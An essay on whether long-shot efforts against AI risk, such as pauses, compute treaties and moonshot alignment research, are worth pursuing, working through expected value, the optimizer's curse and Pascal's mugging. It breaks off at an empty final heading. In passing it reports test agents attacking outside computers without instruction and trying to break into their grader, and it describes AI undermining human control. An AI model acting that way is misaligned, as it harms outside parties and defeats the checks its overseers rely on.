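# When low-probability interventions against AI risk are worth pursuing

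## What counts as a long shot, and why the question arises

A long shot is an effort that will probably fail to reach its stated goal. In work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), long shots include campaigns to halt the development of more capable systems, proposed treaties on computing power, and research programmes that aim to fully solve the problem of making AI safe. Even supporters of such efforts often rate their chances as poor, but they disagree with critics about whether that is a reason not to pursue them.

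A reasonable cutoff for a long shot is a chance of success of roughly 10% or less. Any cutoff is a convention, but this one matches how some philanthropists talk about risky grants. *Hits-Based Giving*, which describes the approach of the large funder Coefficient Giving, uses the example of a $1 million grant with a 90% chance of failing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 premature deaths. In 2016 the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, said it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail", as long as the expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability) was high enough.

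The term "long shot" applies to a goal rather than to the organisation pursuing it. A group that campaigns for a worldwide halt to AI development is pursuing a long shot, but the same group, with the same staff, may have a fair chance of getting a reporting requirement into a national law. A result like this, which falls short of the goal but still offers some protection, is a partial success. Poor odds of achieving the full goal don't imply poor odds of a partial success.

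### The danger, and two terms of art

The worst outcome at issue is an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI might contribute to one by, for instance, helping someone build a biological weapon, but most long-shot proposals target loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines this as a scenario in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". People might lose control gradually by handing over more and more decisions, or the systems might undermine the controls to pursue their own goals. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists extinction as one possible result, along with futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses its place.

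It is still unclear how likely any of this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that capabilities which could undermine human control have improved in testing, and that some models can tell a test from real use, but it finds too little evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into loss of control. Experts' estimates of the likelihood vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A more sceptical review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), finds the scenarios only weakly plausible, though it also favours continued monitoring.

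The worry grew in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing attacked outside computers that nobody had told them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, judged that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. Amodei has a commercial interest in how the public sees the industry, and the incident hurt nobody. Still, it means that part of the discussion now concerns recorded behaviour as well as thought experiments.

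Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It is hard because developers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can learn to score well without learning to do what the score was meant to measure. The OpenAI agents, for example, tried to break into the program that graded them.

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI systems. People who want to restrain AI are drawn to it because it is physical and scarce. In a March 2026 essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, points out that the supply chain for the most advanced chips depends on a handful of firms, such as ASML and TSMC. He adds that large data centres need a lot of power and construction, which are difficult to hide.

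### Three kinds of effort

A pause is a halt or an enforced slowdown in building more capable AI systems. One company can pause alone, either by using its lead to work on safety or by ceasing to compete, but its rivals then carry on. Campaigners therefore mostly seek a pause that binds many companies at once, by law or by agreement. They want to gain time, because even good research on controlling dangerous capabilities is of no use if it comes two years after them. Such a pause is hard to achieve because enormous sums depend on continued progress, and a country that stops while another continues may lose its lead and face the danger anyway.

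A compute treaty is an agreement between states that limits or monitors the compute behind advanced AI. Carlsmith cites a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international treaty to halt further progress, built around a scenario in which the United States and China both join willingly. Reporting and inspections, already used in arms control, could apply to chips and data centres. Such a treaty would reach developers whom no single national law can reach. That reach also makes it improbable, because no world authority can impose the treaty and the states whose signatures matter most are rivals. Better algorithms would make it harder to enforce, because they let cheaters do more with fewer chips and their development is much harder to observe than data centre construction.

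A moonshot alignment agenda is a research programme that would largely solve the alignment problem but will probably not succeed in time. Most safety research aims lower, at making the next generation of systems somewhat more reliable or easier to monitor. The obstacles to a moonshot are more technical than political, so researchers may have all the permission they need and still not find the answer. Carlsmith describes one approach that appeals to people who despair of aligning systems of the present design, which is to use a pause in AI development to create technologies for enhancing human abilities, and then have the enhanced researchers work on alignment. He adds that these researchers, too, may eventually have to experiment on actual AI systems, and would then face the same safety problems.

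Success in one of these efforts can raise the odds that another succeeds. A treaty is one way to enforce a pause, and a pause would give a moonshot more years to work.

### Three probabilities

Discussions of "tiny chances" tend to conflate three quantities. The success probability is the chance that a goal is achieved, whoever achieves it. The marginal probability is the amount by which one effort, such as a donation or a career, changes the success probability. The chance of catastrophe is the chance that the disaster happens.

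In a hypothetical case, informed observers give a treaty on advanced AI a 2% chance of coming into force within ten years. A lawyer considering leaving her firm to help draft it estimates that her help would raise that chance to 2.0001%, an increase of one in a million. She also puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI without a treaty at 2%. This 2% is the chance of an outcome she fears, whereas the treaty's 2% is the chance of one she wants. If she revises the risk to 50%, the treaty becomes far more valuable, but her help still raises its chance by only one in a million. If a change of government instead lifts the treaty's chance to 40%, her contribution might grow, or it might vanish because the treaty would pass without her.

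To find her effect on the risk of catastrophe, we multiply her contribution by the amount the treaty would reduce that risk. If the treaty would halve the 2% risk, it would remove one percentage point, or 100 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Her one-in-a-million share of that reduction is one in a hundred million. If the risk were 50% and the treaty would halve it, her share would be one in four million.

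Probabilities this small are often ordinary, even though they look hopeless in isolation. If ten thousand people each raised the treaty's chances by one in a million, and their contributions simply added up, its chances would rise from 2% to 3%. The online essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* makes a comparison with aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and no single pre-flight briefing reduces the chance of a crash by more than a tiny amount, yet most people admire pilots for preparing.

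The confusion leads to two opposite errors. Defenders of AI safety work are sometimes told that it is a Pascal's mugging, a choice in which a minute chance of an enormous prize overrides everything else, and they answer that catastrophe is likely. Thornley (2026) objects, in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* ("p(doom)" is slang for the chance of catastrophe), that a given person can have almost no chance of averting even a likely disaster. Other people put the risk at one in a thousand and conclude at once that working on it would be foolish. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* observes that a lower risk makes the work proportionally less promising, but this does not rule the work out.

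Estimates of what one person adds are rough. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures impact in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. In one of its models, an additional career in AI safety averts 49 microdooms, or about half a basis point. The essay describes its models as extremely naive. They assume a risk above 20%, and the result depends heavily on how many people already work in the field. The figure is also for safety careers in general, so someone about to join a particular long shot cannot apply it directly.

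### The disagreement

One side argues that efforts likely to fail waste the field's scarcest resources, which are capable people and chances to be heard by legislators. A group that uses both to demand a worldwide halt has less left for safety testing or incident reporting, and officials may discount its next request. Coefficient Giving, though willing to take risks, partly agrees. It says that failed high-risk bets can have real downsides, and it suspects that its own estimates err more often towards optimism. For example, it supported advocacy for stronger pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, which had early momentum, but most of the proposed public money never came. Carlsmith, who favours significant effort on restraint, also rejects the advice that the safety community should all but abandon technical work to campaign for it.

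The other side starts from scenarios in which no likely measure would be enough. Carlsmith addresses opponents of restraint who admit that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only if AI development slows a great deal. He writes that their position in those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die".

The phrase has force only for someone who accepts that such scenarios are realistic, a condition that is easy to overlook. It also leaves open how much effort they deserve compared with scenarios in which better testing or modest regulation would make the difference. Even if an unlikely measure is the only sufficient one, a particular group's work on it may not raise its chance of success at all. The argument from waste also has a gap. A low probability of success implies a low value only with further premises about how much additional work would raise that probability, what partial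 successes would be worth, and what else the people and money could do.

Carlsmith adds that the success probability may depend on what people believe it to be. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The risk of extinction is 50% if one's own country gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a strong reason to rush too. A country that expects its rival to hold back may do better to hold back, because rushing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and victory may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is stable for both countries to rush or for both to go slowly, and expectations help decide which happens. Insisting that restraint will never happen therefore makes it somewhat less likely. The figures are only illustrative,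 and Carlsmith allows that a government that does not believe in the risk might rush whatever it expected of others. His argument is a reason to distrust confident dismissals, but it does not show that the odds are good.

Reasons for dismissing an intervention can also become outdated. Amodei wrote that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, but on 12 September 2026 he called for a slowdown, and within nine hours the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind had endorsed the call, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their support did not mean a slowdown would be enacted. President Trump rejected one and Congress remained divided, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and Amodei still described an outright pause as "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

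Anyone who has to fund, join or judge a long shot therefore needs more than an impression of the odds. The first step is to define success, including partial success, because a probability means little without a definite goal. The second is to calculate the expected value and check whether the probability is too small for that calculation to be a useful guide. The third is to correct the first guess at the odds using base rates from the history of arms control and technological restraint, which show how often comparable efforts succeeded. The last is to consider backfire, where the effort leaves the risk higher than if nobody had made it; the signals that an attempt sends even when it fails; and opportunity cost, or what the same money, people and political attention would have achieved in their best other use. After these steps, it makes sense to judge a particular pause campaign, compute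 treaty or moonshot agenda.

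## How to calculate the expected value of an effort that will probably fail

The calculation for the treaty lawyer, her marginal probability times the risk the treaty would remove, covers only full success. The expected value of a long shot also includes partial successes, which add to it, and backfire, which subtracts from it:

Net reduction in risk = (marginal probability × risk the goal would remove) + (added chance of a partial success × risk it would remove) − (chance of backfire × risk it would add)

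A positive result isn't enough to justify the effort. It also has to exceed the opportunity cost.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a funder is considering a $20 million campaign for an international agreement on advanced AI. The campaign would raise the agreement's chance of coming into force from 2.0% to 2.3%, an increase of 0.3 percentage points. The agreement would cut the risk of existential catastrophe from 20% to 12%, a reduction of 8 percentage points. The campaign's expected reduction in risk is therefore 0.3% of 8 percentage points, which is 0.024 percentage points, or 2.4 basis points.

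The campaign also has a 10% chance of producing a weaker measure, such as a reporting law, that would not otherwise pass and would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That adds 1.0 basis point. There is a 5% chance that the campaign raises the risk by 0.2 percentage points, for instance by hardening opposition. That subtracts 1.0 basis point. The net expected reduction in risk is 2.4 basis points, compared with 2.0 for the best other use of the $20 million, so the campaign is the better use of the money.

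The campaign is only slightly better than the alternative. Each extra percentage point in its chance of backfiring lowers its expected value by 0.2 basis points, so the two are equal at 7%, and above that the funder should choose the alternative. Few people could say with confidence whether a campaign's chance of backfiring is 5% or 8%.

A common mistake is to multiply the whole 2.3% by the 8 points. That gives 18.4 basis points, almost eight times the correct figure, because it credits the campaign with the 2.0% chance that existed without it. A subtler mistake is to base the 8 points on today's conditions. They should measure how much risk the agreement would remove in the futures where the campaign makes the difference, and these may be unusual. If governments would sign only after a frightening accident, they might have imposed some controls after it anyway, and the agreement would then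 remove less risk than it seems to today. For a pause, the reduction also depends on how much a year's delay would improve safety.

### Why the slope matters and the level does not

The formula doesn't include the starting chance of 2.0%, so a campaign that raised the probability from 40.0% to 40.3% would be worth just as much, all else equal. The relevant quantity is how much each additional unit of effort changes the probability.

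Elections show how the chance that an effort changes an outcome differs from the chance that the outcome happens. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the probability that a candidate would need that state to win the electoral college by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. Using forecasts from a week before the election, they found an average chance of about 1 in 60 million, and about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. A vote in Colorado was therefore about six times as likely as the average vote to decide the election, although each candidate's chance of becoming president was the same wherever a voter lived.

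An election is a threshold goal, because support changes who wins only if it passes a certain level. A treaty that needs a fixed number of ratifications works similarly. One more supporter matters only if the total would otherwise fall just short, so how much that supporter raises the chance of success depends on how likely the total is to land right at the threshold.

The level does give some information about the slope. In *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord derived a minimum for the chance of casting the deciding vote in a two-candidate race, assuming that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. On at least one side of the 50% line, the curve therefore never falls as it approaches the line. That side holds at least the underdog's whole chance of winning, spread over half the possible vote counts. The curve is lowest at the line if the spread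 is even, which gives a minimum of twice the underdog's chance divided by the number of voters. With a million voters, the minimum is one in a million for an even race, one in 5 million if the underdog has a 10% chance, and one in 50 million if the underdog has a 1% chance. A two-thirds requirement, like the US Senate's for treaties, lowers the minimum by a quarter.

In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman (2024) argues that the size of a small probability matters, because chances of one in a million and one in a billion lead to very different decisions when the stakes are large enough. He disagrees with the psychologist Paul Meehl, who held that the exact chance of a decisive vote doesn't matter because it is below 1 in 10,000.

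Ord's minimum fails if the distribution has a peak on each side of the threshold for success and almost nothing between them. He considers this implausible for elections, but it is more plausible for treaties. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a shock so severe that every major power signs, and that otherwise none comes close to signing. The treaty then has a 1% chance of passing, but extra lobbying adds almost nothing to that chance, because whether it passes depends almost entirely on the shock.

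Philosophers have had a similar dispute about consumer choices. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. A customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order of 25, so the expected effect of one purchase is one chicken, the same as the average effect. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, answers with the example of a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 5,000 more if sales ever passed 18,000, but anyone who knows the sales record can see that one purchase has almost no chance of triggering the extra printing.

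Kagan's reasoning works for a customer who has no idea how close the count is to the threshold, and Budolfson's for one who knows it is far away. The same distinction applies to campaigns. If earlier campaigners spent $200 million to raise an agreement's chance from zero to 2.0%, each $20 million bought 0.2 points on average. That average is a fair first guess for the next $20 million until the funder learns something about how far away the threshold is. Extra effort may raise the odds if they are low because nobody knows what the goal requires, but it probably won't if the cause is a well-understood obstacle, such as a government that will veto any text.

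### When early work moves the odds more

Whether early work on a 1% goal beats late work on a 50% goal depends heavily on how effort leads to success. Suppose first that a treaty needs a certain amount of support to pass, and forecasts of its support follow a bell curve. If the odds of passing are 50%, the threshold is at the peak of the curve. If they are 1%, it is far out in the tail, where the curve is about one fifteenth as high. A given amount of added support raises the probability of success about 15 times as much for the 50% goal as for the 1% goal.

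A different model gives the opposite answer. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers goals for which nobody knows the required effort to the nearest factor of ten. Its main example is research questions, but it suggests that political lobbying might sometimes qualify. The model spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so every doubling of total resources adds the same chance of success. If a problem might take anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion to solve, each doubling adds about 10 percentage points. Doubling from $10 million costs $10 million, while doubling from $1 billion costs a hundred times as much for the same gain. A plan to spend $10.7 million has a 1% chance of success, and a plan to spend $316 million has a 50% chance, but an extra dollar adds about 30 times as much to the first plan's chance as to the second's.

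That factor of 30 is fragile because it comes from the bottom edge of the range, where the model assumes that the chance of success suddenly starts rising at its full rate. Real problems rarely have such a sharp cutoff. The essay also warns that the model fails when a goal has a large and predictable minimum cost. If a treaty can't work without a $500 million inspection system, the first $10 million can't secure the treaty alone, though it may attract the rest. The model also assumes that the problem is solvable. If there is only a one in five chance that it is, every estimated chance of success must be divided by five.

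Timing matters for other reasons too. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argues that early work is worth more when it corrects the direction of a field, builds lasting skills or brings in more people. He suggests that an hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some tasks also consist of steps that people can't do in parallel, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so starting late may mean not finishing. Early work on a specific danger is worth less, because people see distant problems poorly. They may choose the wrong problem, or do what others would have done anyway. Ord thought specific research done too soon could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

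These multipliers must exceed the bell curve's factor of 15 for early work on the 1% goal to come out ahead. If an early hour on that goal produces a hundred later hours, it is worth more than six times as much as an hour on the 50% goal, but if it produces only ten, it is worth less. When Ord was writing, surveyed experts gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040, which left decades for recruits to bring in more recruits. When the decisive choices may be only a few years away, early recruiting has less time to produce later work. Early work on a 1% goal therefore looks best when the field is small, the difficulty is unknown and the work involves slow steps that someone must finish before an opportunity comes. It looks worst when the obstacle is well understood, or when others will do the same work later with better information.

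### Ranges and sensitivity checks

Nobody can know these inputs precisely, so it is better to give each one a range and see how the result changes. The table does this for the $20 million campaign. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their central values. The last column gives the input's break-even value, at which the campaign matches the alternative's 2.0 basis points.

| Input | Central value | Range | Net result (basis points) | Break-even point |
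|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the agreement's chance | 0.3 points | 0.1 to 0.6 points | 0.8 to 4.8 | 0.25 points |
| Risk the agreement would remove | 8 points | 4 to 10 points | 1.2 to 3.0 | 6.7 points |
| Chance of a weaker measure | 10% | 2% to 20% | 1.6 to 3.4 | 6% |
| Chance of backfire | 5% | 1% to 15% | 3.2 to 0.4 | 7% |

All four break-even points lie inside their ranges, so an error in any one input could reverse the decision. The campaign raises risk by 2.4 basis points if every input takes its worst value and lowers it by 7.8 if every input takes its best. The result depends most on the increase in the agreement's chance, so further research should probably begin there, for example by asking which legislators or governments are undecided and what has changed their minds before. The alternative needs a range too, or the comparison will favour whichever option the funder has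 examined less closely.

The central value in the formula should be the average outcome rather than the most likely one. Suppose the campaign has a 90% chance of doing nothing for the agreement and a 10% chance of adding 3 points. The most likely effect is zero, but the average is 0.3 points.

A less obvious error is to multiply the averages of inputs that are correlated. Strong agreements, for example, are usually harder to reach than weak ones. Suppose the campaign is equally likely to end up backing a weak text or a strong one. It would raise the chance of the weak text by 0.5 points, and that text would remove 4 points of risk. It would raise the chance of the strong text by 0.1 points, and that text would remove 12 points. The averages are still 0.3 and 8, which multiply to 2.4 basis points. But the weak text is worth 2.0 basis points and the strong one 1.2, so the true average is 1.6.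 With partial success and backfire cancelling out as before, the campaign is now worth less than the alternative. The remedy is to calculate the value of each scenario separately and then average the results.

### The optimizer's curse

Even unbiased estimates can mislead when people use them to choose the best option. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. Every estimate contains some error, and the option with the highest estimate has probably been overestimated, so whoever chooses it should expect its value to fall short of the estimate.

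In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero. The estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation (typical spread) of one. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. This optimizer's curse weakens as the real differences between options grow. According to the pair's corrected 2007 figures, when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. When the values lie three standard deviations apart, the excess shrinks to 0.07 and the success rate rises to 98%.

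Suppose a funder compares three campaigns that would each reduce risk by exactly 2.0 basis points, using estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 3.0. The highest estimate will average about 4.5, more than twice the true value. The $20 million campaign beat its alternative by only 0.4 basis points, which is small compared with that overestimate. If the funder picked the campaign from a list of similar proposals, selection alone could easily explain its lead.

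Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is excessive optimism about the chosen option, not a mistake in choosing it. This is right when all the estimates are about equally uncertain, since the highest one is then still the best bet, but not when some are much rougher than others. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 15 well-evidenced options and 15 speculative ones. The true values of the two groups had the same average and spread, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative option had the highest estimate in 93% of simulations, and in most of those the well-evidenced option with the highest estimate was better. Ignoring the speculative group saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

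Estimates for long shots are rough, like those for the speculative group, so a long shot's place at the top of a ranking should be treated with suspicion. But the simulation also assumes that speculative options vary no more in true value than ordinary ones. Supporters of long shots would deny this, since they argue that a few are worth vastly more than anything safer.

### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

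The standard correction pulls each estimate towards a prior, what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. Holden Karnofsky argued for applying it to philanthropy in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He compares a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars to one with three reviews averaging five. Most people would trust the first more, because three reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is exceptional.

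If both the prior and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected value is a weighted average of the prior's mean and the estimate. The weight on the estimate is 1 ÷ (1 + r²), where r is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of true values. In titotal's simulation, r was 0.5 for the well-evidenced options and 2 for the speculative ones, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With these weights, the evaluator chose a well-evidenced option 90% of the time and made the better choice in 75% of cases, up from about 30%.

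Karnofsky concludes that a larger claim with equally poor support can deserve less weight in absolute terms. Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and an estimate of X has an error with a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is then X ÷ (X² + 1), so a claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. A flat discount doesn't have this effect. If someone assumes that a claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless and multiplies it by 0.0001, a large enough claim will still have a large expected value.

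However, the result depends on the shape of the prior. In a comment on the essay, Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but denied that a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale, is the right prior for such extreme cases. A distribution with fatter tails gives more probability to very large effects, so it would shrink large estimates much less. Another commenter, David Barry, tested how much the result depends on the prior's assumed spread. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for one type of health charity and assumed that it was in the top 5% of charities. The centre of the prior is then about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, and about $260 if they span one.

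Karnofsky concedes that a prior needs a reference class, and that people can reasonably disagree about whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. He prefers to rely on informed intuition but admits that it can become an excuse for believing what one wants. Coverage Critic (2019) goes further and argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood. titotal, who favours correction in principle, notes that a bad correction can add new errors, and that it will overcorrect if the estimates share the same mistakes.

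Whether to fund the $20 million campaign or the alternative can depend on the prior. Suppose that $20 million spent on AI safety typically removes 1.0 basis point of risk. The campaign's estimate is 2.4 basis points, with a standard error of 3.0, and the alternative's is 2.0, with a standard error of 1.0. If the true value of such spending varies little, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the campaign's estimate shrinks to 1.1 and the alternative's to 1.5, so the alternative wins. If true values vary a great deal, with a standard deviation of 10, the estimates shrink only to 2.3 and 2.0, and the campaign wins again. The campaign pulls ahead once that standard deviation exceeds about 4.4. A funder who backs the campaign on these numbers is therefore also assuming that some ways of spending $20 million are many times better than the typical one. That assumption needs its own evidence, which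 past campaigns might provide. A second estimate from an unrelated method would also help, because its errors would partly cancel those of the first, and the combined estimate would need less shrinking.

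## When a probability is too small for expected value to guide

The expected value formula has no lower limit on probability, so it favours a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of success if the prize is big enough. Many people conclude that they should stop trusting it below some probability. Philosophers mostly look for that threshold using invented cases, in which they can set the numbers exactly.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and offers Blaise Pascal a bargain instead. Pascal maximises expected utility, counts two happy days as twice as good as one, and values the 10 livres in his wallet at one happy day. The mugger claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. The expected gain is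 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

Pascal reasons better earlier in the conversation, when he gives the mugger perhaps a one in 1,000 chance of repaying 100 livres but a much lower chance of repaying 20,000. If the probability he assigned always fell at least as fast as the promised sum grew, no promise could tempt him. This resembles the correction that shrinks large, poorly supported estimates, and it would protect him from most real muggers. It fails once he commits to a fixed probability, because the mugger can then raise the sum. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) describes a mugger who wants a pint of beer and claims no magical powers. He appeals only to how much the long-term future might hold and to the minute chance that an everyday act could affect it.

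### The case for fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that, however good a guaranteed outcome is and however small a probability, there is some finite prize so large that the small chance of it is better. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, illustrates a closely related choice with a donor who has $2,000. The donor could save one person from malaria for certain, or fund research that has a tiny chance of allowing endless happy lives in the far future by running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. Wilkinson finds it counterintuitive to choose the research but argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse.

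The simplest argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly smaller chance of success is always worth accepting if the prize grows enough. The second is transitivity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain, and a very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more seems better still. After about 21 million such steps, the chance of success is below one in a billion. By transitivity, that last gamble is better than saving the one life.

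An opponent can deny that the trade is always worth accepting, and Wilkinson concedes that this denial may seem easy to accept. Two further arguments make it harder. Suppose no prize, however large, makes a one-in-a-billion chance better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If some prize would make it better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying every number of lives by 1,000 changes the ranking, although the choice has the same structure. If no prize would, then a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize is no better than even the most trivial certain good. There must then be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as we like, where an astronomical prize at the lower probability is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

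Wilkinson's other argument concerns events that nobody can now affect. Suppose each additional good thing adds less to the value of the world, so that the total never passes some ceiling. The ranking of two gambles can then depend on how much good already exists, including how well life went in ancient Egypt. A donor choosing between charities would have a reason to study Egyptology, which seems absurd. The philosophers Russell and Goodsell have objected to this argument, and Wilkinson defends its premises against them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

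Most people reject fanaticism by intuition, and Wilkinson doubts that intuition is reliable here. In one experiment, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that the conviction against fanaticism grows stronger with reflection. The experiment shows that people neglect some chances they ought to care about, but a one-in-a-quadrillion chance may not be among them. It is therefore better evidence against dismissing a treaty with a 1% chance of working than for paying the mugger.

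### The devil's 50,000 trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the alternatives to fanaticism are also hard to accept. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, which multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99.

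| Trades accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks good, yet someone who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. Every theory of choice therefore has one of three unpleasant results. A reckless theory ranks the last ticket above the first, which is essentially fanaticism. A timid theory rules out at least one trade, however many years the devil adds. A theory that gives up transitivity ranks every ticket above the one before it, but doesn't rank the last above the first.

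Recklessness causes problems beyond the mugger case. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each term adds one unit to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every possible payout is finite. A reckless person would therefore rather play again than keep any amount they won. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good to every finite good.

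Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and may set it aside when it produces paradoxes. That is a sensible response to the puzzle about the devil, but it is less help to a funder, who still has to know whether a particular campaign lies in the range where the theory fails.

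### Three ways to refuse the bargain

The most direct response is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Bradley Monton defended this in 2019, arguing partly that people live only once. The usual argument for maximising expected value is that gains and losses average out over many gambles, but nobody lives long enough for one-in-a-quadrillion chances to average out. Wilkinson replies that in moral matters the gambles of countless people can average out together. This reply works when the gambles succeed or fail independently, but not for a million donors supporting a single treaty, because they all share one result.

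A threshold also needs a rule for what counts as one outcome. An agreement on advanced AI might have a 1% chance of coming into force, while an agreement signed in Geneva on a particular Tuesday by exactly 94 states has a chance far below one in a million. If outcomes are divided finely enough, every version of success falls below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends of the range, except to break ties. But under their revised rule, a prize of 10⁸⁰ lives with a chance just below the threshold is no better than one life with a chance just above it. A chance just above the threshold can also still outweigh any certain good if the prize is large enough, so the rule permits long shots almost identical to the ones it forbids.

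Ignoring probabilities below a threshold can also lead to inconsistent choices over time. Suppose a funder ignores chances below one in 100,000, and a treaty must pass two independent stages, each with a chance of one in 1,000. At the start, the treaty's chance of passing both is one in a million, so the funder would give up all involvement for a dollar. If the treaty passes the first stage, its chance rises to one in 1,000, and the funder would pay a great deal to be involved again, even though its values haven't changed.

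Another response is to put a ceiling on value, so that bigger prizes eventually add almost nothing. The objection about ancient Egypt applies here too, and there are others. Suppose 10 billion happy years are close to the ceiling, and a fair coin decides between those years and an hour of misery. A person might then refuse to risk one more second of misery to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years, even though the chance of winning is 50%. A ceiling can also favour some long shots. If humanity will probably have a wonderful future, the world's total value is probably near the ceiling, and saving one more life adds very little. Extinction would leave that value far below the ceiling, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction may count for more than saving the life.

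Some donors avoid long shots for a different reason. They dislike the thought of having made no difference, so they may prefer saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 10,000, even though the long shot saves 10 lives in expectation. Hilary Greaves and colleagues objected to this attitude in 2022. Suppose a thousand such donors face a disaster that will kill 10,000 people unless enough of them contribute, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000. Each donor who contributes adds one in a thousand to the chance of preventing the disaster, so if all of them contribute, they are certain to prevent it. If each saves one life for certain instead, they save 1,000 people and the disaster kills 10,000.

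Aversion to risk in the difference one makes can also conflict with concern for the people at risk. Suppose that if a donor does nothing, a coin toss will save 10 people on heads and nobody on tails. The donor could instead arrange for it to save nobody on heads and 11 people on tails. This is plainly better, since it offers the same odds of saving more people. But compared with doing nothing, it saves 10 fewer people on heads and 11 more on tails, so a donor who is sufficiently averse to risk in that difference will refuse.

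Every response to this problem faces serious objections. Tarsney (2026) concludes in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rational people may hold a range of attitudes to extreme risks, and that only the most sweeping versions of fanaticism and its opposite are irrational. So a funder who declines to pay the mugger isn't necessarily making a mistake, though a general refusal to act on small chances is harder to defend.

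### Do long shots on AI fall in this range?

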